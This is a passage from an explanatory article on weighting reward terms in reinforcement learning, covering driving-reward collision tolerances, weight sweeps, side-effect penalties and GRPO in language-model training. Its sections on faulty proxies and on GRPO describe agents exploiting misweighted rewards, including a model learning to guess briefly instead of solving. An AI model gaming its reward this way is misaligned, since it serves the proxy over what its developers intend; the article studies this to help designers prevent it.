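By a rough count, the agent earns more by staying at the water than by travelling to food nine steps away, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. A successful trip earns 2.7 points on the way there, about 10 for ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. On about six trips in ten, the agent also becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. Each rating is reasonable by itself, but the ratings don't reflect how long the agent can stay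 in each situation.

About 83% of the participants rated situations in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Even a participant who warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, meaning tuning a reward until it suits one algorithm but works poorly with others. They retrained agents on all the rewards the participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that beat their final choice under at least one algorithm. The required margin was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, or four steps in an episode of 200. That margin is small, and a rejected reward had to win under only one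 of the three algorithms, so 68% may overstate the problem. Some differences were much larger, though. One person's rejected reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger under one algorithm, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward.

A larger experiment without participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards with a simple algorithm, then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Lowering the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07. Some change is natural, because a lower discount factor makes a distant meal worth less. But changing the learning rate, which does not change the goal, gave a correlation of only 0.11. Good results with one set of training settings are therefore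 weak evidence that the weights will work with another.

Lack of expertise may not be the main obstacle. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI training to direct an agent either by naming a goal or by assigning rewards. Participants did about equally well with both but strongly preferred goals. However, the tasks involved no chance, and random thirst is much of what makes Hungry-Thirsty hard.

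### Units and exchange rates

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so the designer can add the terms without weighting them. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, which officials use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If the warehouse earns $4 per delivery and an average collision costs $100 in damage and injuries, one collision cancels the earnings from 25 deliveries. At that price, the robot learns the slow policy without any speeding term.

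A warehouse manager can dispute the sentence "we would give up 25 deliveries to prevent one collision" without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. Putting weights into words like this also makes bad ones easy to spot. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined, which came with the driving simulator CARLA, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. The penalty for wrecking the car was therefore equal to the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. The agent does lose more than that, because a crash ends the episode and it can earn nothing on the rest of the route.

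Adding rewards can be wrong even when their units are comparable. Suppose a taxi service earns reward in proportion to the share of each route it completes. A service that always drops passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for their own commutes, and most passengers would probably agree. No weight on this term will separate the two services, so the designer has to change how it measures progress.

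### Finding the collision rate a reward allows

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from before 2022, and studied ten of the rewards in detail. They compared three episodes: a successful drive, a drive that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the successful drive first, the parked car second and the crash last. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash above staying parked, so they favour driving over parking however often the car crashes. On a one-kilometre route, for example, the CARLA reward gives the crash 501 points and the parked car 0.

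For the other two rewards, there is a collision rate at which driving and parking score the same. If p is the share of drives that succeed, this indifference point satisfies

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the total reward of an episode.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds and covers 20 metres, and that the episode stops after 20 seconds.

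| Episode | Time penalty | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses in 4 seconds | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes after 2 seconds | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits for 20 seconds | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Setting −1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which means about 5.06 successful crossings for each crash. The car also drives half a crossing before each crash, so it covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or about 110 metres, per collision. A car that drives farther than this between collisions earns more by driving than by waiting. The other reward, for driving among pedestrians, had its indifference point at 1.02 kilometres per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash, and report that a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable even under this stricter reward.

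A designer can also start from a target crash rate and solve for the weight. If the collision penalty is c, the indifference point is (c − 0.9)/1.8 successful crossings per crash. Setting that point at the drunk teenager's record of roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, or 100,000 crossings, requires a penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10. This comparison is harsh, because an intersection is far more dangerous per metre than an ordinary road, but even a standard a hundred times more lenient requires a penalty of about 1,800.

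The allowed collision rate also depends on the other terms. In a harder version of the task, with the view blocked, the time limit was 60 seconds, so the penalty for waiting was 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the indifference point drops to about 47 metres per collision, although the collision weight is still 10. A designer therefore has to repeat the calculation after changing the time limit or the time penalty.

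Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a large collision penalty may teach an untrained agent never to move. They reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. In the second case, the designer still judges the finished agent by the full penalty.

### Checking against ranked episodes

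People find it hard to say whether the penalty for a collision should be 50 or 90 points, but they can often say which of two episodes was better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns such judgements into a score for a reward function, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. When there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs of episodes that the reward function and the person rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

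In one example, a successful drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option is a car that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. It averages 4 points, so it ranks above the parked car, but a person would probably rather leave the car parked. The reward matches the person's ranking on five of the six pairs of options, so the agreement score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The disagreement also indicates how to change the weight, since a crash penalty of more than 90 points would rank the risky car below the parked one.

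The check needs few episodes if they are varied. In Hungry-Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores based on 12 episodes correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. They also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. However, the ranking attributed to the expert was computed from the number of steps without hunger, so it had none of a real person's hesitation or inconsistency.

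A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the score helps people set weights from scratch. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Everyone could see the total reward their weights gave to each episode in 15 ranked pairs, and six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time for those six and 20% for the other five. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 points, which implies that one person's agents nearly always landed on the pad and the other four people's almost never did. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it would have been about half as large if one more person in the smaller group had succeeded. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44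 times on average.

A perfect score shows only that the weights fit the chosen pairs. Slow drives alone would not expose the courier robot's low collision weight, so the designer should include fast drives, crashes and long periods of doing nothing. How people compare episodes also matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) distinguishes judging an episode by its total reward from judging it by how far it fell short of the best possible behaviour. It reports that training people to judge the second way did not carry over to a new task, possibly because the training tired them.

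Language models can also write reward functions. Muslimani and colleagues left such tools out of their 2026 study because most need to train agents as they go, which takes too long for an interactive session. A tool that rewrites the reward after each training run automates trial and error, so it may well overfit the reward to one algorithm, as people do. Ranked pairs and indifference points require no training and work on any finished reward, whether a person or a model wrote it.

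Knox and colleagues include both in a list of eight checks. Failing any of the first five shows a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Helper terms with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used helper terms |
| Preference order | The reward and people rank two episodes in opposite orders | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash above parking |
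| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows too many accidents | All 9 allowed more than a drunk teenager's record |
| Loopholes | The trained agent earns reward through unwanted behaviour | A racing car kept to the track centre instead of the best line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | All 10 rewards left out at least one outcome |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count; collision and repair penalties would overlap |
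| Trial and error | Designers tune the reward until the agent does well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or task settings | 9 of 10 papers had gaps |

### Outcome-only rewards and helper terms

The main argument for rewarding only outcomes is that the agent then trades off only things people value. If the weights are right, any trade-off that increases the total reward also makes the result better overall. Adding a helper term removes this guarantee. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such a term is also hard to weight, because nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake.

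Designers add helper terms because outcomes can be too rare to learn from. In the original Hungry-Thirsty experiments, rewards that were positive for eating and zero otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that when being hungry earns slightly less than zero, every action the agent has tried looks worse than those it hasn't, so it explores. A reward that never goes below zero lacks this effect. A small constant penalty may therefore provide some of the benefit designers expect from a more elaborate helper term, and it doesn't change the ranking of policies in a task of fixed length.

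Other algorithms did not need helper terms. When Booth and colleagues compared 107 of their participants' rewards, the plain reward for eating performed best under two of the four algorithms they tested. Every algorithm available to the participants could learn without helper terms, yet 97% of participants added them. The sensible default is to try the outcome-only reward first and add a helper term only if the agent fails to learn.

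One kind of helper term is safe in theory. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. In Hungry-Thirsty, the potential could be 1 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. With γ = 0.99, the term adds 0.99 when the agent quenches its thirst, subtracts 1 when it becomes thirsty, and subtracts 0.01 for each further step without thirst. This rewards the agent for going to the water but not for staying there.

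Over a whole run, the potentials cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the starting state's potential. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in a task that never ends, these potential-based terms do not change the ranking of two policies that start from the same states. If the task does end, the last state's potential is also left over, so the designer should set it to zero.

For other helper terms, Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the agent learn. The warehouse could train its robot with and without a speeding penalty, then score both policies on deliveries − 25 × collisions. If the policy trained with the penalty scores lower, the warehouse should remove the penalty.

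## Testing the weights on learned control policies

Exchange rates and ranked episodes help a designer choose weights, but the designer has to train agents to see which policies they learn. In a weight sweep, the designer trains the same agent several times, changing one weight each time. In an ablation, the designer trains it with a whole reward term removed. Robotics papers often include one or the other, but many report too little for readers to tell which objective the agent did worse on.

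### Running a weight sweep

A good weight to start with is one that is uncertain and could do serious harm if wrong, such as the collision penalty. Helper terms come next, because their weights have no natural exchange rate to check against. The designer should change one weight at a time and keep everything else fixed, including the training settings, because they can also change which weight works best.

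Weights can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the test values should be multiples of each other, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control* (2026) varies each of two smoothness weights tenfold in both directions for a controller of heat-driven fluid flow. A tenfold range would be too narrow for the warehouse robot. Its intended speeding weight is 1, and a test at 0.1 would reveal the switch to the medium policy but miss the much worse switch to the fast one at 0.0625. The designer should keep widening the range until the behaviour has changed in both directions, or until the weight has reached a value nobody would choose.

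The random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values. In the fluid experiment, three runs with identical weights and different seeds gave heat-transfer scores between 1.834 and 2.111, a spread of about 14%. A run with one smoothness weight set to 0.005 scored 1.879, which is inside that range. Its average squared difference between neighbouring actuators was 0.729, slightly above the 0.568 to 0.687 of the three reference runs. This is weak evidence that the weight had an effect. Even if it had none, a fourth run would fall outside the range of the other three half the time, because each of the four is equally likely to be the highest or the lowest.

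It is better to train several seeds at every setting. Suppose a weight has no effect and the designer trains three seeds at each of two values. One time in ten, all three results at one value will still beat all three at the other. With five seeds each, this happens about once in 126 times. The designer should also look at the individual runs. Near a threshold, some seeds may learn the slow policy and others the medium one, and the average of their results would describe neither policy.

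Total reward can't be compared across runs with different weights, because changing a weight changes the scale. The warehouse robot earns 9.5 points at a speeding weight of 1 and 13 points at a weight of zero, when it is most dangerous. A success rate can also mislead. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* measured both how often a robot completed its task and whether it took the requested route. At large weights, the success rate recovered to the level of the original policy, but only because the robot had stopped following the request.

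A low count of harmful events can be just as misleading. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot with a speed limit. One training method, which mixed old experience into each update, averaged 667 violations, compared with 7,368 for ordinary training. But the robot trained this way mostly kept to the limit because it had never learned to run well. It earned a reward of only 505, compared with 2,079 for ordinary training.

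For each run, the designer should report every objective in its own units. The report should include the objectives whose weights did not change, because collateral harm appears only in those objectives.

Testing four new values for each of three weights with five seeds takes 60 training runs, plus five for the original weights. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a way to use fewer runs, applied to steering a ship. The designers multiplied the reward for following the path by λ and the reward for avoiding obstacles by 1 − λ. During training they drew λ at random on a logarithmic scale and gave it to the policy as an input, so they could test many weights with one network. Separate runs are still a better test of the final choice, since a network that has to work for every weight may work poorly for some.

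Some sweeps work as hoped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Controller for 3D Path-following and Collision Avoidance* (2020) reports on an underwater vehicle trained at several settings of a similar trade-off. As the designers put more weight on avoiding obstacles, the vehicle strayed further from its path and collided less. At the most cautious setting, it avoided collisions in 99.25% of 400 test runs.

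### A sweep on a skidding car

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from a skid on a slippery road and avoid the obstacles ahead. The reward combined distance from obstacles (weight 0.8), progress along the road (0.2), and a group of comfort and stability terms (0.2). At the end of each drive, the car gained 50 points for regaining its grip or lost 50 for spinning, leaving the road or hitting something. With these weights, the car succeeded in 81.8% of 500 test drives. This was close to the best possible result, because in 87 of the 91 failures the obstacles blocked every path the car could still take.

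Lee and Kong then changed each weight by half in either direction, retrained the car and tested it on 100 drives.

| Weight changed | Success when halved | Success when raised by half |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles | 78% | 65% |
| Progress | 59% | 73% |
| Comfort and stability | 38% | 66% |

The drop to 78% could be due to chance, since a success rate measured on 100 drives has a standard error of about four points. The larger drops are too big to be due to chance in the test drives alone. However, Lee and Kong don't report the range across training seeds for these settings, so some of the variation may come from training.

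Surprisingly, a higher weight on keeping away from obstacles made the car fail more often. Lee and Kong suggest that it became too conservative to recover from the skid. This is plausible, but the success rate is not enough to confirm it, because spins, road departures and collisions all count as failures. The drop to 38% after the stability weight was halved is ambiguous for the same reason. It could be neglect, if the car spun more often, or collateral harm, if the car lost control and hit more obstacles. Counting each type of failure separately would settle both questions.

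The stability terms also had more influence than their weight suggests. Lee and Kong describe the distance term as having two-thirds of the total weight, but that term ranges from −1 to 1, while the stability group is the sum of four terms with the same range. With a weight of 0.8 on the distance term and 0.2 on the stability group, each of the two can add or subtract up to 0.8 points per step, so halving the stability group's weight was a bigger change than it looked.

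### Nine faulty proxies in four simulations

Pan and colleagues held each faulty proxy reward constant and varied the agent to test whether more capable agents do more damage with the same reward.

The tests used four simulations. In the first, the agent controlled the acceleration of a few automated cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. In the second, an epidemic simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, the agent decided each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules. In the third, the agent flew the plane in the Atari game Riverraid. In the fourth, the agent set the insulin dose of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes every five minutes.

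Pan and colleagues trained each agent on a proxy and scored it on the true reward. For all nine proxies, they varied the size of the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The table shows whether the true reward dropped and whether the drop was sudden.

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward dropped | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too low | Misweighting | No | No |
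| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too low | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health cost too low | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost missing | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Weight on smooth movement too low | Misweighting | No | No |
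| Atari | Penalty for shooting added | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces treatment cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweightings led to a drop, compared with four of the five other faults. This is weak evidence that a wrong weight is a fairly mild error, because Pan and colleagues chose the proxies by hand and tested only one wrong weight for each misweighting. A weight that did no harm may be on a plateau, like a speeding weight of 0.8 in the warehouse, and a slightly lower one might have caused a jump.

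The sudden shifts resemble those jumps, although here the weight stayed the same. Suppose the warehouse robot's speeding weight is wrongly set to 0.06. A small network that can learn only the slow and medium policies will choose the medium one, which earns 12.26 points. A larger network that can also learn the fast policy will exploit the wrong weight by choosing that policy for 12.28 points, and the intended reward will fall from 8.5 to 1.

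The results of a sweep on a small agent may not apply to the large one that the designer plans to use. The designer should retest, at full size, at least the weights that looked borderline.

### Were the harmless misweightings harmless?

Pan and colleagues' other results make the three harmless cases less reassuring. In the Atari task, the true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward did not drop as the network grew. But when Pan and colleagues varied training time instead, both rewards rose at first, and then the proxy kept rising while the true reward fell. Testing only network size would therefore have missed the harm from this misweighting.

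There is a similar tension in the traffic results. To create test cases for methods that detect bad policies, one of the researchers compared the true rewards of policies of different sizes and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The team dropped the ambiguous ones. Of the remaining policies, 7 of 10 were problematic in the misweighted merge task and 9 of 12 in the misweighted bottleneck task. If these are the two traffic misweightings in the table, most policies trained with too low an acceleration penalty were also problematic.

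The labels show that policies trained on the same misweighted reward differed widely in true reward. Because the labels are relative, they do not show that seven policies failed any fixed standard. The table mainly tests whether the true reward fell as the network grew, so a proxy that produced equally bad policies at every size would pass. Measuring the damage done by the wrong weight itself would also require training agents of each size on the true reward and comparing the results.

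Pan and colleagues tested two further kinds of capability. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the agent's actions to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulation, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. The proxy reward again hardly changed, while the true reward fell slightly. A designer who watched only the proxy would have missed both declines.

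The problem occurred even when the two rewards were highly correlated. For each network size, Pan and colleagues ran two versions of the agent 30 times each, one from the first 1% of training and one from when the proxy reward was highest. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated under both versions, though less so under the later one. Only the traffic proxy that replaced commute time with average speed had a negative correlation. Correlation measures whether runs that score better than usual on one reward also tend to score better on the other, so it does not show what happens when training moves the agent to a different kind of behaviour.

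In the glucose task, the agent trained on the patient's health risk, while the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who cannot easily afford treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

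Many readers would call this agent the better one and treat health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. Pan and colleagues' own summary lists minimising health risk as the objective. Anyone comparing results on this task across papers should check which reward the agent trained on.

### Removing a term and lowering its weight

The epidemic proxies suggest that leaving a term out can be worse than giving it too little weight. When the penalty for health cost was too low, the true reward did not drop. When the proxy left out political cost, larger networks learned to impose strict rules early, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but would have been hard to defend politically. Because this comparison involves two different terms, a cleaner test would lower the weight of a single term to half its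 original value, then a tenth, then zero.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) comes closer to such a test. Its driving planner, which chooses among possible manoeuvres, used a reward for progress, comfort and distance from other cars. Changing the weights had only a minor effect on performance, but removing a term noticeably reduced it, and removing the progress term reduced it the most.

One reason for the difference is that even a tiny weight can break ties. If two manoeuvres are equally safe and comfortable, any positive weight on progress favours the one that moves the car forward, whereas a weight of zero leaves them tied. A tiny weight is no longer enough once the other terms favour a different manoeuvre. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, agents with a completion bonus of 0 or 0.25 moved the simulated hand towards the button but typically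 failed to press it, while a bonus of 0.5 was usually enough. An ablation therefore shows whether a term is needed, but finding how large its weight must be requires a sweep.

The effect of removing a term may also appear in a different objective. *PGTT* (2025) describes a four-legged robot rewarded for moving its feet in a set rhythm. Without that reward, the robot's success rate on stairs fell from 83.4% to 75.5%, but it followed speed commands about as well as before. Testing only how well it followed speed commands would have made the term seem unnecessary.

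*SafeDojo* (2026) includes ablations and a sweep. A robot arm had to follow written instructions, such as moving an object, without touching nearby obstacles. One network scored its progress, and another, the safety head, predicted contact with obstacles. Training multiplied the safety head's prediction by a safety weight and subtracted the result from the reward. All of the following tests used a single task. With the complete system and a starting safety weight of 0.3, the arm completed the task in 60% of runs and did so without a collision in 48%.

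Removing the safety head lowered the share of collision-free successes to 38%. Removing the progress reward had a much larger effect, lowering the success rate to 3%, because the arm then had no incentive to complete its task and rarely did so by chance.

Training without the safety constraint also harmed the task itself, reducing ordinary success from 60% to 40%. The arm was free to take shortcuts, but those that hit obstacles blocked it, loosened its grip and knocked the target out of place.

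The sweep varied the starting value of the safety weight.

| Starting safety weight | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Both measures peak at a starting weight of 0.2, so the arm did worse with too much weight on safety as well as with too little. The system adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the average predicted cost exceeds 0.2 and lowering it otherwise. Each update changes the weight by only 0.05 times the difference between the average predicted cost and 0.2, so even with no predicted cost, the weight falls by just 0.01. Going from 0.6 to 0.2 therefore takes at least 40 updates, and training lasted between 20 and 100. A system that adjusts its own weight can still depend heavily on the starting weight the designer chose.

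The sweep does not show why the arm failed at 0.6. It may have become too cautious to reach for the object, or training may have gone wrong in some other way. Among the runs it completed, 72% were free of collisions, compared with 83% at a starting weight of 0.1, so the higher weight did not make its successful runs safer. Collision counts for the failed runs would help show whether the arm held still or fumbled.

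### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

The clearest example of an abrupt change comes from SafeLife, a set of test games based on Conway's Game of Life. An agent moves through a grid of living patterns and should complete its task without disturbing unrelated patterns. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, published by the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, describes how agents behaved under different penalties for side effects.

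When the task was to remove patterns, agents with small penalties performed well, and the exact size of the penalty hardly affected their performance or side effects. Above a penalty of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing because the agents stopped doing the task. No penalty reduced side effects without hurting performance, since performance fell first.

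The penalty alone cannot explain the results in the range in between. Suppose an agent trained at a medium penalty removes fewer patterns than one trained at a low penalty and causes just as many side effects. The low-penalty policy would then earn more reward even at the medium penalty. The agent trained at the medium penalty would therefore have missed a better policy, so better training might help where changing the weight would not.

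Creating patterns was harder. The agents could get a fairly high reward or few side effects, but not both. Weights & Biases scored them with the formula

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0, and every trained agent scored lower. The scoring formula is itself a weighted sum, and it penalizes side effects so heavily that a side-effect level of 0.375 cancels the full 75 points for the task. With a smaller coefficient on side effects, some of the same agents might have beaten the inactive one, so the results of a sweep also depend on the weights used to score the agents.

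In the third task, the agents had to find an exit, and the experimenters varied both the penalty and the discount factor. The penalty affected the score much more than the discount factor, which had only a weak effect. The experimenters had expected a higher discount factor to help because it makes a distant exit worth more. Larger penalties reduced side effects, but these remained substantial. No setting reliably taught the agents to walk through the sturdy yellow patterns, which recover by themselves, and avoid the fragile green ones. The agents had apparently not learned to tell the two apart, and changing the weight on side effects cannot make up for that.

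Weights & Biases did not vary the discount factor in the pattern-creation task. They kept it at 0.97 because exploring agents often destroy a pattern soon after they create it. If creating a pattern earns 1 point and destroying it 23 steps later loses 1 point, a discount factor of 0.97 reduces the loss to about 0.5, so creating the pattern is still worthwhile. At 0.99 the loss is about 0.8, and at 1 it cancels the reward. The discount factor therefore changes the balance between a reward and a later penalty even when both weights stay the same.

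### Over-cautious policies

An agent that stays idle to avoid a penalty may have found the best policy for its reward, or training may have failed to find a better one. *Trajectory First* (2025) describes a robot that had to press a button. When the experimenters greatly increased the collision penalty, policies trained with an existing method never touched the button, and their final return was close to zero. With the same high penalty, the experimenters then tried a method that added an earlier training phase to give the policies a good starting point. All of these policies pressed the button and earned a much higher return. The high penalty had made a good policy harder to find, but one still existed.

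To check whether doing nothing is best under the reward, the designer can take a policy that completes the task, perhaps one trained with a lower penalty, and score it under the high penalty. If it scores higher than the inactive policy, the problem is in the training, and the designer can keep the penalty.

A missing incentive can also cause excessive caution. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a legged robot whose main objectives were to match a commanded speed and to avoid falls and collisions, which ended the episode. The speed reward was an exponential function of the error, and with this reward alone the robot stayed too cautious and never crossed the difficult terrain. This is probably because the function is almost flat far from the target, so a robot standing still gains little by moving slightly faster but loses all further reward if it falls. The designers added a bonus for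 any forward speed within a band around the command and did not have to reduce the penalty for falling.

Units can make a penalty excessive without anyone noticing. Besides the running robot, Coursey and colleagues tested a robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. They used a penalty weight of 5 in both tests. For the running robot, each step above the speed limit counted as 1, so the penalty was 5 points. For the arm, the weight was multiplied by the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug lying on its side, at 90 degrees, incurred a penalty of 450 points per step.

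With this penalty, the arm succeeded in 14% of its attempts, compared with 88% without it. Its total cost fell from about 130,000 to 25,000. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the method probably puts safety ahead of performance in this task. The difference in units may explain much of that, and the obvious next step would be to test a range of smaller weights. Some caution may be unavoidable, because the mug stood between the arm and its target. Two other methods, which adjust the penalty automatically, succeeded even less often, at 12% and 1%. But another safety method kept a success rate of 85% at roughly half the cost of the unpenalised arm, so it was possible to reduce the cost substantially with little loss of success.

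### The same penalty in the reward and in the loss

A penalty can also have no effect because the designer puts it in the wrong place. Training adjusts a network to reduce the loss, which the algorithm calculates from the rewards and the network's own outputs. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward or add it to the loss. Coursey and colleagues compared these two options on the running robot, using a weight of 5 for both.

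| Penalty | Final reward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward | 1,631 | 393 |
| In the loss | 2,037 | 6,423 |
| None | 2,037 | 6,423 |

The penalty worked as intended when it was part of the reward, but it did not reduce violations when it was part of the loss. The robot earns roughly its speed in metres per second at each step, and the speed limit is about 3.2, so with the penalty in the reward, exceeding the limit is worthwhile only above about 8.2 metres per second.

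Coursey and colleagues report identical results with and without the penalty, to the last digit, including the standard deviations across five seeds. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other parts of the loss, but even a weak penalty would have changed the results slightly. Unless they repeated a row by mistake, the penalty had no influence.

The training algorithm changes each network parameter θ according to how the loss changes with θ. The speeding cost recorded during a run is a fixed number C, so adding 5C to the loss raises it by the same amount for every θ and doesn't change the direction of training. If the designer instead subtracts 5C from the reward, the algorithm rates the actions that led to speeding as worse than average and makes them less likely.

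Before starting a sweep, a designer can check for this fault with two short training runs that use the same seed, one with the intended weight and one with a weight a thousand times larger. If the agent breaks the limit in both runs and the policies are identical, the penalty is not reaching the agent, and changing the weight will have no effect.

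## Weighted rewards in language-model training

In language-model training, a reward weight can have no effect because the training method rescales the rewards before using them. Developers often combine a primary reward for the main task, such as a correct answer, with auxiliary rewards for side properties such as brevity or tidy formatting. Giving each auxiliary reward a small weight is a natural way to keep it from outweighing the primary one, but this precaution can fail under GRPO.

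### How GRPO can erase a small weight

For each prompt, GRPO works in four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example eight.
2. The reward function gives each answer a total reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The outcome is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

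If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and a brief answer earns 0.1. On a hard problem, none of the eight answers is correct and four are brief. The brief answers get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the average and standard deviation are both 0.05. The brief answers therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If brevity earned only 0.001, the average and standard deviation would both be 0.0005, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. On this prompt, any brevity weight above zero has the same effect.

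A rare behaviour gets an even stronger push. If only one of the eight wrong answers is brief, its advantage is about +2.65.

A single correct answer changes the picture:

| Answers in the group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct and long | 0.9 | +2.61 |
| 4 wrong and brief | 0.1 | −0.22 |
| 3 wrong and long | 0 | −0.58 |

The brief wrong answers now score below the average, so training makes them less likely, as the designer intended. The effective weight of brevity therefore depends on how often the model solves the problem, and is highest on problems the model can't yet solve. This effect can reinforce itself, because if shorter answers are correct less often, more groups contain no correct answer, and more prompts train the model towards brevity at full strength.

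Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group without correct answers, a brevity weight of 0.001 would then give the brief answers an advantage of only 0.0005.

### Guessing and solving

Li and colleagues study the conflict between two rewards in a simple mathematical model. An agent faces one prompt and has three actions. One earns nothing, and we can call the other two guessing and solving. A guess is always brief and is correct with probability η. Solving produces a brief, correct answer with probability η. Otherwise, the answer is long and is correct with probability ρ.

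With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing gives the correct answer 10% of the time and solving gives it 91% of the time. But guessing always earns the brevity reward, while solving earns it only 10% of the time. If each reward has a weight of 0.5, guessing earns 0.55 on average and solving earns 0.505.

The theorem covers every symmetric rule for combining the two rewards in which an additional success never lowers the combined reward and one success gives a higher reward than none. If η and ρ are both below 1, training with GRPO under any such rule eventually makes the agent guess every time, regardless of how it behaved at the start.

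Guessing earns more than solving, so a good optimiser should find it. By the theorem, this happens even if the agent starts out solving more often than guessing. In one example, the agent initially solves 45% of the time and guesses 5%. Solving becomes more common at first, but guessing then takes over and reaches 99% after 10,235 updates. If the true reward is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, it rises at first and then falls towards 0.19, although solving every time would earn 0.83.

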